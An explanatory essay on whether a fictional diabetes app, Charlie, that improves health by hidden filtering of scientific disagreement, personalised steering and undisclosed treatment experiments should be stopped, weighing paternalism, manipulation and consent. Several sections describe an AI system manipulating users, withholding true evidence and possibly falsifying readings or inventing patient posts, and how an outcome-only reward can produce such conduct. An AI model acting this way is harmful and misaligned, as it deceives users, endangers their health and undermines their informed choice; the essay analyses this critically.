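# Should an AI that improves population health by ethically questionable means be stopped?

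## What is the case, and what would stopping it mean?

Public health ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with efforts to improve the health of whole populations and what those efforts may do to the people in them. One of its oldest questions is how far a health programme may go without people's permission. AI systems raise it again because software that advises millions of people about their health can also choose what each of them reads, vary their treatment to see what works, and learn from their records, all without asking them. Such methods, called "questionable methods" here, may well make people healthier, but they also bypass, mislead or fail to consult the people they affect. Whether someone should stop a system that relies on them depends partly on what is wrong with the methods and partly on how much health would be lost without them.

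### The Charlie case

Princeton University's *Automated Health Care App* is a fictional teaching case study about a diabetes app named Charlie. According to Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics' *Case Study Methodology*, the writers based their cases on existing AI technologies and told them from several points of view so that readers would examine circumstances and incentives rather than look for a bad actor. The trials in the story are invented, so their results are useful for asking what would follow if such methods worked, but are not evidence that they do.

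In the story, medical researchers at a university hospital want to help people with type 2 diabetes, a chronic condition in which the body does not produce or use insulin well. Over time, high blood sugar can lead to heart disease, stroke, blindness and amputation. In the United States, the disease is most common among people with low incomes and among American Indian, Black and Hispanic people. Patients can manage it, but this takes a lot of work. They test their blood several times a day and inject insulin, calculating each dose from their current blood sugar, the carbohydrates they expect to eat and the exercise they expect to do. Many don't keep up with this routine, and even careful patients often miscalculate the dose.

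Charlie reads users' blood sugar through the skin with a smartwatch's sensors and calculates a dose, which they still inject themselves. It also sends personal reminders to eat well, exercise and test. Its algorithms use data from users to improve later advice. The app also includes a forum, which the developers meant to be a neutral collection of diabetes research, with the newest items on top, and a place where isolated patients could find company. Charlie analyses what people write there and adds it to their individual profiles.

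The hospital's institutional review board, which reviews research on human subjects, approved the project with little trouble. In the first trial, users followed medical advice more closely than a control group, had lower blood glucose and showed better mental health. Racial minorities benefited less than white users. The forum went badly. Users ganged up on one another, used "pseudoscientists" as an insult, and formed clusters around shared beliefs.

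The developers then set up a group of machine learning researchers, the Benevolence Team, to deal with both problems and look for other ways of doing good. The team polled users, held open discussions, and started using data that represented minorities better. Nobody in the story objects to the change in data. Three changes followed that were more contentious.

Charlie could predict which users were least likely to follow its advice by comparing their behaviour with that of earlier users. The team noticed that people who had seen articles denying that obesity is a risk factor for type 2 diabetes were less likely to test their blood when prompted, and that something similar was true of people who had read about disagreements among scientists. So the team decided to flood high-risk users with material that tied the disease to lifestyle, and to keep reports of scientific disagreement from them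 as far as it could. The evidence for this policy was only a correlation. People who already distrust doctors may be the ones who open such articles, in which case hiding the articles would change little.

The team also changed how the forum ranked items. Instead of listing the newest first, the software listed those that users generally accepted or approved of, then filtered them to suit each person's profile. The team did this partly to make the forum more pleasant and attract more people.

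In the last change, Charlie experimented on a subset of users with the "multi-armed bandit" technique. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Similarly, Charlie gave some users a treatment protocol that looked worse for them on current data, to learn how well it worked, and used the results to improve its advice in general. All the protocols came from accepted diabetes care.

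In a follow-up study, the same research subjects received the new version without being told explicitly what had changed. Health measures were better than with the first version, with the gains concentrated among minority and at-risk users. The forum became busier and somewhat less hostile.

People began to object when the researchers published their results and methods. Civil libertarians and patients' rights advocates objected to the paternalism. They held that each user should be able to see all the relevant information and decide what to believe, even if that led to worse choices. Some research subjects felt manipulated, and those who suspected that they had received the inferior advice resented being used for other people's benefit. Users also complained about consent and transparency. They wanted to know how Charlie built their profiles, decided what advice to show them and chose people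 for the inferior protocols, and the published papers had not described any of the algorithms.

The developers replied at a live-streamed conference. They argued that surveys and forum activity showed most users welcomed personal suggestions, that the strategy worked, and that people with their knowledge and position had a responsibility to act on it. They saw little use in opening up the algorithms, since even they could not reconstruct how a trained model reached its outputs. They defended the experiments by saying that every option was established care, so nobody had really been at risk, and that the fine print of the original release forms gave the researchers wide latitude.

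Parts of this reply do not address the complaint. Users who praised Charlie's suggestions did not know about the service's filter. The Benevolence Team itself decided to keep scientific disagreement from high-risk users, and it could have described that decision in a paragraph, however opaque the trained model may be.

### Paternalism, autonomy and consent

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers three conditions for the concept on which the civil libertarians relied. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting to do, Z when:

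1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does so without Y's consent;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Autonomy is a person's capacity and entitlement to govern their own life by their own values. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference. His second condition can hold even if Y has refused nothing, because Y may be unaware of what X is doing.

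Charlie's filter meets all three conditions if users of a medical app have a right to learn that specialists disagree. The experiments fail the third condition, because the researchers are not acting only for the user's good. A user who gets the worse-looking protocol gets it so that Charlie can learn, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Her complaint therefore has to be that the researchers used her for the sake of others. The re-ranked forum falls in between, because the team wanted both a better experience for users and more users. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" is too strong for mixed motives like these.

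Other definitions would classify the case differently. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. The filter might not count as paternalistic under this definition, since people express no preference about a filter they have never heard of. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty, even if the interference is merely indifferent to the person's values. Dworkin's definition and this wider one are more useful for hidden methods, because neither requires the victim to have noticed and protested.

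Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not sufficiently informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. Dworkin illustrates the difference with an example from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, in which a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody present can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knew and still wanted to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "weak" and "strong" as synonyms for "soft" and "hard", but Dworkin uses "weak" for correcting the means people choose to their own ends and "strong" for overruling the ends themselves.

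The Benevolence Team could claim, up to a point, to be soft paternalists. A user who believes that obesity has nothing to do with diabetes is in roughly the position of the man at the bridge, and removing the article that told her so guards against a mistake of fact. But a soft paternalist supplies the missing knowledge and then lets the person decide, and the filter has no such second step. Reports that scientists disagree are also often true, and keeping a true report from a competent adult because of what she might do with it is much closer to hard paternalism.

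Hard paternalism is difficult to justify. In *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, Wilkinson (2025) argues that the best case for many policies, such as tobacco taxes and limits on fast-food outlets, is paternalistic, and that this case often fails because advocates overvalue health and undervalue autonomy. He accepts smoking as the only case where the evidence shows that people's unhealthy choices are mistaken enough to justify interference. Unlike people who simply enjoy sugary drinks, Charlie's users took up an app to manage their diabetes, so most of them presumably want the health that the team wants for them. This helps the developers' case, but it doesn't show how much else a user would give up for better blood sugar.

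Software can decide that question for her without anyone noticing. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term "machine paternalism" for systems that pursue a value their programmers picked and ignore others the patient may hold. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life and ignored quality of life. The Benevolence Team aimed to get users to follow medical advice, and the story mentions no setting where they could enter other priorities.

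Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who understands the proposal. The release forms in the Charlie case fall short of this by the developers' own account, since they argued that users would have found the permission if they had read the fine print. Looser models of consent exist for research on data. Under broad consent, people agree in advance to a wide range of more or less specified future uses. Under dynamic consent, they keep making decisions through an online platform. The fine print looks like an attempt to extend broad consent from the use of data to the choice of treatment. Dynamic consent would have been easy to offer, since every user already had the app open several times a day.

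### Measures that protect other people

Much public health work interferes with people to protect others, so it is not paternalistic. Quarantine confines a person with Ebola for the sake of those she might infect. Bans on smoking in public places protect people who would otherwise breathe the smoke, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics*, some writers think such bans became politically possible in the United States only once the public believed that second-hand smoke was dangerous. These measures rest on the harm principle, which philosophers trace to Mill and which holds that preventing harm to others is the only justification for interfering with a person's liberty against her will. Supporters often defend even motorcycle helmet laws this way, by pointing to the medical resources that injured riders use up, though critics reply that this stretches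 "harm" too far.

Little of this applies to Charlie. Type 2 diabetes is not infectious, and a patient who skips a blood test mainly endangers herself. The argument from medical costs still applies, but it has the same weakness as before. The experiments do benefit other people, but the harm principle permits interference only with those who would harm others, so it does not justify enlisting people who are harming nobody.

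Another justification for not asking each person is that some public health measures can't be limited to those who agree. A town, for example, cannot fluoridate only some households' water. But Charlie already treats every user separately and reaches each of them through a screen, so asking them would be easy.

### National Charlie

The Princeton story gives no figures for how much Charlie improved health, and any argument about trade-offs needs some. It mentions that a for-profit company might one day take over the app and release it to the public. National Charlie is an imaginary version of the system after such a release, with invented figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

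Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to combine gains in length and quality of life into one total. One QALY is one year of life in full health. Years in poorer health count for less, so two years at half of full health make one QALY.

National Charlie has 5 million users. It prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and each prevented death yields 10 QALYs, for a total of 10,000 a year. It shows filtered evidence to 500,000 of its users without their knowledge.

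Averaged over all users, the gain is 0.002 QALYs a year each, or about seventeen and a half hours of full health. No user receives that average gain, because it comes from the one user in 5,000 who escapes death, and no one can identify that person. The 10,000 QALYs count only deaths prevented, not any blindness or amputation that the system prevents. They also measure the effect of the whole system, so they don't show how many of the 1,000 people would have lived with the dose calculator and the reminders alone, and how many owe their lives to the filter or the experiments.

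### Five things that "stop it" can mean

Nobody in the Princeton story asks for Charlie to be shut down. The advocates want users to see all the relevant information, and the users want to know how the system treats them. The question "should it be stopped?" has at least five possible answers, not only on and off.

1. Leave it alone. National Charlie goes on as before, and the 500,000 users go on reading filtered evidence without knowing it. This is a decision as well. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public health measures on an "intervention ladder" by how far they intrude on choice, with doing nothing on the lowest rung, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the Council holds that even this rung requires justification.
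2. Disclose the methods. The filter, the ranking and the experiments continue, but users learn about them. Disclosure can be thin, such as published code or a clause in the terms of service, or it can be what Princeton University describes as a richer transparency, in which the developers share their ends, means and reasoning with the people affected. Disclosure alone gives nobody a way to refuse, unless the company adds one.
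3. Remove one function. The company switches off the filter, say, or ends the experiments, and everything else keeps running. The story's first trial had already raised this option in a milder form, since the developers could have dropped the quarrelsome forum and kept the insulin advice.
4. Suspend the system. All of it goes offline for a time, while someone investigates or repairs it, with the expectation that it may return. Users go back to working out their own insulin doses in the meantime, so a suspension needs a plan for their care.
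5. Close it for good. The service ends, and users need a permanent replacement. The company also has to decide what becomes of the records and profiles it has collected.

People who argue about "stopping" the system can mean different things by it. Someone angry about the experiments may want only the experiments to end. Someone who answers that 1,000 people a year will die is thinking of closure or a long suspension, and is assuming that nothing would replace the dose calculator. If the questionable methods were disclosed, or all of them were removed, National Charlie would still calculate doses and send reminders to 5 million people. This can be called the open version. The only deaths that count against that change are those that the hidden methods prevent and the open version would not.

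## Which of the system's methods are objectionable, and why?

Charlie's methods range from reminders that few people would mind to experiments that users resented once they heard of them. The elements of informed consent (understanding, competence and voluntariness) offer a way to compare these methods. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) uses the same elements to classify the effects of AI systems and finds that the systems can strengthen or weaken each one.

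Reminders generally interfere least with a user's thinking, followed by personalised steering, selective information and deception. Singling people out, experimenting on them and using their records can be mildly or seriously objectionable, depending on how the developers do it.

### Reminders and defaults

Charlie's reminders are the least troubling of its methods. The user sees each one, knows what it is for and can ignore it. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) hold that a system truly assists people only if it helps them advance the plans and projects that matter to them. A reminder to test does this for someone who installed the app to manage her diabetes. But an hourly reminder doesn't help her if she has decided that two tests a day are enough, so she needs to be able to make the reminders less frequent or turn them off.

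A default is whatever happens if the user does nothing. Defaults are a standard example of a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or changing its cost much. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because many people leave a form as they find it. Charlie's calculated dose works similarly, because injecting the dose shown on the screen is much easier than working out another.

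The forum has to put something at the top, but the developers still have to defend the order they chose. Defenders of nudges often point out that some default is unavoidable. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) responds with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

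Charlie's users could also lose the habit of calculating their own insulin doses and become worse at it, which would make any later suspension of the app more dangerous. Hofmann cites evidence that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy became worse at assessing cancer themselves. An app could reduce this risk by showing how it reached each dose and letting users practise the calculation.

### Personalised steering

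A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way, and anyone can see how the shelf is arranged. Software can nudge each person differently and change the nudge whenever she returns. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a "hypernudge". In a passage that Hofmann quotes, she describes such techniques as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent".

The basic technology already exists outside fiction. A lecture from the University of Oxford (2021) describes three- and nine-month trials in which wearable and phone sensors recorded each person's current situation, and an algorithm repeatedly decided whether to send a notification. Charlie also chooses what users read and draws on what they have written. Someone who posts late at night that she is afraid of losing a foot is looking for comfort from other patients, but Charlie adds her words to her profile and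 could use them to pick the message most likely to frighten her into testing. The story doesn't mention such a message or any rule against one.

According to Hofmann, AI can undermine voluntariness by using intimate profiles to target people's fears, or by changing the order or emphasis of information in ways they don't notice. Appealing to fear can be legitimate, as when a doctor tells a patient that diabetes can lead to amputation. It is objectionable when the software chooses a fear because the patient is bad at resisting it, whether or not it fits her actual risk.

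Personalisation also makes abuses harder to find. If a health department puts up a misleading poster, one critic can object on behalf of everyone who walks past. But each Charlie user sees something different, so people outside the company cannot easily tell what it shows them. To make steering acceptable, the developers would have to label personalised items, state what information they had used, avoid using signs of distress to personalise, and keep the plain newest-first list easy to reach. Notices alone may achieve little. Kühler (2021) observes in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* that even people who know about an algorithmic filter may follow its results because it is convenient.

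### Selective information

The developers moved from presenting options to controlling evidence when they introduced the filter for high-risk users. The philosopher Breakey discusses a very similar practice in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), in which a persuader withholds a true fact so that someone will reach the right conclusion. He calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions, each of which can be checked against the filter.

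1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim. The Benevolence Team wants high-risk users to believe that their way of life affects their disease and that medical advice deserves their trust.
2. The persuader sincerely holds the claim to be true and justified. Nothing in the story suggests that the team doubts it.
3. The persuader knows of some true information that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim. Reports of real disagreement among scientists fit this description. Articles denying that obesity is a risk factor do not, if what they assert is false.
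4. The persuader deliberately leaves the information out, for fear that it will mislead. The team did so when it minimised high-risk users' exposure to disagreement. Giving them more articles about lifestyle would not have been enough to meet this condition, because Breakey allows persuaders to put their best evidence first.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The developers had presented the forum as a neutral collection of research.

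The filter's two parts deserve different verdicts. Removing false articles is a kind of paternalism about beliefs, but Breakey doesn't count it as rational manipulation, and users of a medical app might expect it, much as they would expect a science teacher to leave out conspiracy theories. Removing true reports does count, because it meets all five conditions. The developers can't use lack of space as an excuse. Breakey accepts that excuse from someone with only a few minutes to make a case, but not from someone in repeated contact with the other person, and Charlie's users open the app several times a day.

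The damage to a user's understanding is easy to miss because everything she reads may be true. She overestimates how settled it is, so if specialists disagree about a treatment she is considering, she will not know to ask her doctor about the disagreement.

Announcing the filter would weaken the charge considerably. In Breakey's example, judges keep some evidence of a defendant's past misconduct from jurors, but the jurors know that such rules exist. A user who knew that Charlie left out scientific controversies could look for them elsewhere or decide that she preferred a calmer forum. The announcement would have to be prominent, because Breakey still counts it as suppression if the filter is mentioned only in fine print to keep people from noticing. If users could also turn the filter off, accepting it would be a real choice.

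### Is the filter manipulation?

Breakey's definition covers only one practice. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is in general, and their accounts imply different ways to fix the filter.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this excludes Charlie's filter, which depends on users reading the articles, thinking about them and drawing conclusions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the strict version also excludes nearly everything else that is called manipulation, including guilt trips and exaggeration. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence, includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by dropping the idea of bypassing. He defines manipulation as intentionally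 interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. A user who tests her blood partly because she believes that all scientists agree does the right thing for a partly wrong reason.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The filter clearly fits this definition. The definition is too narrow, because nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though anyone can see them happening. But it explains why users felt manipulated only after the researchers published their methods. It also implies that full disclosure would end the manipulation, even if the developers changed nothing else.

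On a third account, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether the method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The Benevolence Team chose articles by looking at which readers went on to test their blood. The same procedure would have favoured a misleading article if it had been associated with better testing. The team could reply that it wasn't wholly indifferent to reasons, because it used only scientific information. But it didn't ask whether a high-risk user, given a fair account of the evidence, would have reason to trust the advice. Disclosure would not correct this fault, so the team would have to start choosing articles for how well they inform people.

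The view that manipulation is trickery gives a less stable result. It holds that a manipulator tries to get someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced attention. Some supporters judge the fault by the influencer's own standards. The team could then argue that it was correcting a mistake, since it thought high-risk users were too distrustful. Others use objective standards, under which a false impression of consensus is a fault whatever the team believed.

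Several philosophers, among them Anne Barnhill and Sophie Gibert, doubt that anyone needs a definition to settle practical cases. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. The filter has two such features, both of which the developers would have to fix: concealment and the choice of evidence by its effect on behaviour.

### Outright deception

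In the story, Charlie never tells users anything false about their health. The closest case is the forum, which the developers had introduced as neutral and then quietly changed. But an app like Charlie could lie in ways that improve its results. It could overstate a user's blood sugar so that she skips dessert, or generate posts by invented patients who praise regular testing. Hofmann describes a similar trick in politics, where campaigners disguise their messages as the views of ordinary people so that readers think they are following their peers.

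Deception directly damages people's understanding by giving them false beliefs, and any consent based on those beliefs is defective. In Charlie's case it would also be physically dangerous, because users inject insulin based on the app's readings, and too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. Even a harmless lie would give everyone who discovered it a reason to doubt whether their next dose was right.

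Disclosing the deception doesn't solve the problem, because a lie no longer works once the developers announce it. Deception respects users only if they arrange it themselves, as people do when they set their alarm clocks ten minutes fast. A user might similarly ask an app to round her readings up. Without such a request, deception in a medical device is hard to justify.

### Singling out people who may not comply

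Charlie's predictions about who will ignore its advice are not unusual. Good clinics do something similar when they call patients who tend to miss appointments. Princeton University asks whether the researchers had a responsibility to single out users who were getting less benefit than others, and it is hard to see how they could have closed the racial gap in results without looking at who was falling behind. So the main problem is how the developers use the predictions, not that Charlie makes them.

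Charlie's prediction of who would skip blood tests determined who would see less of the scientific debate. This treats a forecast about behaviour as a finding about competence. People skip blood tests for many reasons, including the poor mental health and lack of access to care mentioned in the story, and neither of these makes a person unable to handle a report that scientists disagree. A soft paternalist needs some sign that a particular choice is uninformed, and Charlie's prediction doesn't provide one.

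Some predictions will also be wrong. If National Charlie's predictions were correct four times out of five, then 100,000 of the 500,000 users whose information it filters would have followed the advice anyway. They would lose information without gaining any health. The software might also mark minority users as high-risk more often than white users, since the first version served minority users worse. The developers would then be restricting minority users' medical information more than white users' in the name of equality.

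An app could find out what people understand by asking them. Hofmann points out that AI systems can adapt an explanation and check whether someone has grasped the key points before she decides. The app could then give a better explanation to a user who had misunderstood the risks, and help one who had understood them with whatever was stopping her, such as the cost of supplies. Singling people out to offer them more help is acceptable if they can learn that it is happening and decline.

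### Undisclosed experiments

The objection to Charlie's experiments depends on why a system would deliberately give someone the treatment that looks worse. The story gives no figures, but a small invented example shows why it would do so.

Suppose Charlie can recommend either of two standard treatment plans, A and B, and counts a month as a success if the user's blood sugar stays within its target range. So far 100 similar users have tried A, with 60 successes, and 10 have tried B, with 5. A's success rate so far is higher, at 60 per cent against 50, but so few people have tried B that its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 25 and 75 per cent.

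If Charlie gave every new user the plan that looked best, they would all get A. B's record would stay at 5 out of 10, and Charlie would get no new data that could show B to be the better plan. So it gives A to 80 of the next 100 users, which computer scientists call exploiting the existing data, and B to the other 20, which they call exploring. Suppose that B works for 70 per cent of such users and A for 60, and that the results match these rates exactly.

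| Stage | Record of plan A | Record of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| After 100 new users, 80 on A and 20 on B | 108 of 180 (60%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| After 100 more, 20 on A and 80 on B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 75 of 110 (68%) |

After the first hundred users, B has overtaken A, so Charlie reverses the shares. Of the second hundred, 68 succeed, compared with the 60 who would have if everyone had stayed on A. Real bandit algorithms usually shift the shares gradually, and can keep separate records for different kinds of people, since the best plan may differ between groups.

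The 20 people who tried plan B in the first round were lucky. If B's true success rate had been 50 per cent, as it seemed to be, 10 of them would have succeeded instead of the 12 expected on A. Two more people would have spent a month with poorly controlled blood sugar so that Charlie could confirm that B was worse.

This can reasonably be defended, because when the 20 received plan B, nobody knew which plan was better, and both were accepted care. An ordinary randomised trial that kept splitting patients evenly would have put just as many people on the worse plan in these two rounds, and more in later rounds if Charlie went on favouring B. But patients in an ordinary trial know that they are in one. Charlie gives its users personal recommendations, which they will naturally take to be the app's best estimate of what would help them. The 20 explorers did not receive its best estimate, so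 they misunderstood the advice they were acting on and had no chance to refuse a risk, however small, that Charlie imposed on them largely for the sake of later patients.

The experiments could become acceptable without losing most of their value. Charlie could ask users whether they were willing to try plans it was unsure about, give everyone who declined the plan that currently looked best, and exclude frail patients. A review board could limit how much worse than the best plan another plan may look before Charlie stops offering it. National Charlie would still have plenty of volunteers, since even 1 per cent of its 5 million users is 50,000 people. Volunteers may differ from other users, perhaps by being more diligent, so the results would be less reliable for people who refused. Ordinary medical trials have the same drawback.

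### Use of records without consent

Charlie learns from its users' data and from anonymised records that the hospital collected in other experiments. A person whose old record helps to improve the dose calculator may never have heard of Charlie. She has no say in whether to contribute, so the objection is that her contribution isn't voluntary. Her understanding and competence are unaffected because nobody is steering her. The objection is fairly mild if the record cannot identify her and helps to give others a more accurate dose.

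Charlie's analysis of forum posts is more serious, because users wrote the posts for one another. Here the records do identify people, and the developers use them to influence the people who supplied them. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that people tell more to a system that seems sympathetic, and may not foresee what will happen to the information. Users would probably reveal more to a friendly chatbot than they do on a forum.

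Separate permissions would answer much of this objection. A user could let her readings improve the dose calculator but keep her posts out of her profile. Kühler recommends building privacy into such apps from the start. Much of the concern would also go away if the analysis ran on the user's device and the data stayed there. If a company took over the app, it would need to ask users again before using their records for new purposes, because people who gave data to a university hospital did not necessarily mean to give it to a business.

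### How a reward for health can produce these methods

In the Princeton story, people chose the methods. The Benevolence Team met, looked at the data and decided on the filter. A more automated Charlie could end up using much the same filter without any such meeting.

The researchers in the Oxford lecture's trials recorded each person's history as a series of states (the person's situation), actions (what the software does) and rewards (numbers that measure how well things went). Imagine a version of Charlie that can choose any article, message or treatment plan, and whose only reward is better blood sugar. Suppose 70 of 100 high-risk users test on time after reading an article about lifestyle, and 62 of 100 after reading one about a scientific disagreement. If testing improves blood sugar, the software will show the lifestyle article more and more often and gradually stop showing the other,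 even though no one has written a rule about hiding disagreement and the software has no concept of hiding anything.

The other methods can arise in the same way, because the reward has no penalty for false statements or for failing to ask permission. The effect of an article varies between people, so the software does better if it gives different treatment to people who are unlikely to comply. Forum posts give it more data about each person, which improves its predictions. It gets more reward in the long run if it tests uncertain plans on some users now. If it writes its own messages, one that exaggerates the risk of amputation may score higher than an accurate one.

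Carroll and colleagues describe this with a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an incentive to control something if its actions can affect its reward through that thing. In Charlie's case, the article affects the user's beliefs, which affect her testing, which affects her blood sugar and, through it, the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to control her beliefs. It may never act on this incentive, for instance because it has too little data or training. A system that plans over a long period has more opportunities to do so, since it can change a person's outlook gradually.

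Designers can remove such incentives by restricting what the system may do or by penalising influence. They can also train it with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect the user's beliefs or moods. But a health app is meant to influence people. A fair reminder and a slanted article both work through the user's mind, and designers can't tell them apart from the resulting blood sugar reading, so they have to specify which kinds of influence are off limits. They could let Charlie choose only among messages that people have checked for accuracy and balance, keep reports of scientific disagreement outside its control, and bar it from trying out treatment plans on anyone who has not agreed. With these limits, the system might score lower on blood sugar alone.

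### Can software manipulate, or be a paternalist?

Many definitions of manipulation require intention, which software is usually thought to lack, so if nobody chose the filter, it may seem that nobody manipulated the users. Carroll and colleagues propose a weaker notion of intention, by which a system intends something if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They stress that this is not a claim about machine minds. The test is hard to apply because it usually requires knowing what the system predicts about the world, and many systems keep no readable record of their predictions.

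The hidden-influence account does not require intention if it depends only on the user's awareness, since she is equally unaware of the filter whether a committee or an algorithm created it. Klenk's account requires someone who can be careless about reasons, more plausibly the operator who set the reward than the software. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that even human manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. They need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how they do it. This describes a company that rewards the system for blood sugar results alone and never checks what it is showing people.

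Kühler concludes that a health app can itself be the paternalist. He derives four conditions for paternalism from Dworkin's definition and applies them to the app.

A paternalist must act intentionally. Apps have no intentions, but Kühler thinks goal-directed behaviour is enough if the system chooses its own means to the goal. A paternalist must also have some idea of what is good for the other person. An app has only a measurable target that its programmers defined, but it behaves as if it had such an idea. The third condition is that a paternalist must interfere with liberty or autonomy. An app linked to other devices could restrict what people do, as a car might not start for a drunk driver. Any persuasive app can also affect how people decide, for example by leaving options out of its suggestions.

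Finally, it must act without consent, which seems to rule out an app that people install on purpose. Kühler replies that consenting to an app is not consenting to each influence it has. He compares the app to a friend you have told to offer advice whenever she likes. You could still object if you found she had been hiding good options from you because she thought they would do you no good. The argument is convincing, since users who agreed to receive advice can't have agreed to a filter they didn't know about. It applies to Charlie whether or not software can be a paternalist.

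Kühler also believes that apps are too simple for some kinds of paternalism. They cannot detect whether a person values health for itself or as a means to other things, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether they are correcting her means or overruling her ends. Hofmann disagrees, because AI systems already predict people's preferences in medicine and elsewhere, and can then serve or override them. He finds that "algorithmic paternalism", as he calls it, can take all the traditional forms. He argues that it differs from them because there seems to be no "pater", no parent figure whose intention lies behind the interference. A patient who suspects her doctor of paternalism can demand an explanation, but with an opaque system she may find no one to ask, and may be unable to tell whether it is restricting her choices for her own good or for the provider's.

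The obvious objection is that the provider is still involved. It defined the target, let the software choose what users read, and profits from the results or takes credit for them. Kühler considers a version of this objection in which the real paternalist is a health insurer that makes its patients use the app. He answers that when parents tell an older child to look after a younger one, the older child who gives the orders is a paternalist too. This may be right, but the parents are still paternalists, so the example does not support his further claim that paternalism by AI can no longer be traced back to human engineers. He also accepts that the app cannot justify its notion of health and that people have to.

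Carroll and colleagues state that describing a system as having intent does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety however unpredictable it becomes. Klenk adds that generative AI redistributes responsibility and sometimes obscures it, but does not eliminate it. The designers of an automated Charlie might truthfully say that they never decided to hide scientific disagreement, but they did decide what to reward and what to leave unchecked.

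## How much health do the questionable methods add?

Charlie's developers defended their methods partly by saying that the strategy worked. That can refer to Charlie's total benefit, which is the health users would lose if Charlie disappeared and nothing replaced it, or to the added benefit of the questionable methods, which is the health users would lose if Charlie kept running without them.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people with type 2 diabetes to three groups. The first gets ordinary care, the second gets the open version of Charlie, and the third gets the full system, which includes the questionable hidden methods. After a year, 1,000 of every 100,000 people in the first group have died, 984 in the second and 980 in the third. The full system has prevented 20 deaths per 100,000 people compared with ordinary care, and 4 compared with the open version. Those 4 are the contribution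 of the questionable methods. Among National Charlie's 5 million users, the full system would prevent 1,000 deaths, of which the open version would prevent 800 by itself. The questionable methods add the other 200, or 2,000 QALYs at 10 QALYs per death prevented. The full system adds 10,000 QALYs in total, so using that figure for the health lost by removing the questionable methods overstates the loss fivefold.

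To prove that a product works, a developer will usually compare only the full system with ordinary care. That trial can establish the 20 deaths but provides no information about the 4.

The fictional Princeton story also doesn't show how much health the questionable methods added. Users were healthier with the second version, but that version also drew on data that represented minorities better. The better data alone could explain why minority and at-risk users gained most. The filter could also have contributed, since it was aimed at users who were unlikely to follow advice. So even within the story, the developers know only that the changes together were associated with better health.

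### Trials of whole systems

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, so the groups should be alike in everything else. If one group ends up healthier, the system is the likely cause, provided the difference is too large to be luck. Several recent trials have tested clinical AI this way and measured patient outcomes.

One trial used software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It covered 15,965 hospital patients, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In the intervention group, the software sent each patient's doctor a report, with a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the control group, or 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. No other randomised trial in the review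 reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 77 hospitals in China, 38 to use a decision support system for stroke care and 39 to continue as usual. The 21,603 patients had all suffered an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. Those in the hospitals with the system had a lower risk of a new vascular event, such as another stroke, over the next three months. *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (American Heart Association, 2024) describes the intervention as "multifaceted". The result therefore supports adopting the whole package, but a hospital that disliked one part could not tell from it how much of the benefit it would lose by dropping that part.

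The third trial had a good result that is easy to overstate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading breast scans from 105,934 Swedish women. In one, two radiologists read the scans without AI. In the other, AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them spot cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

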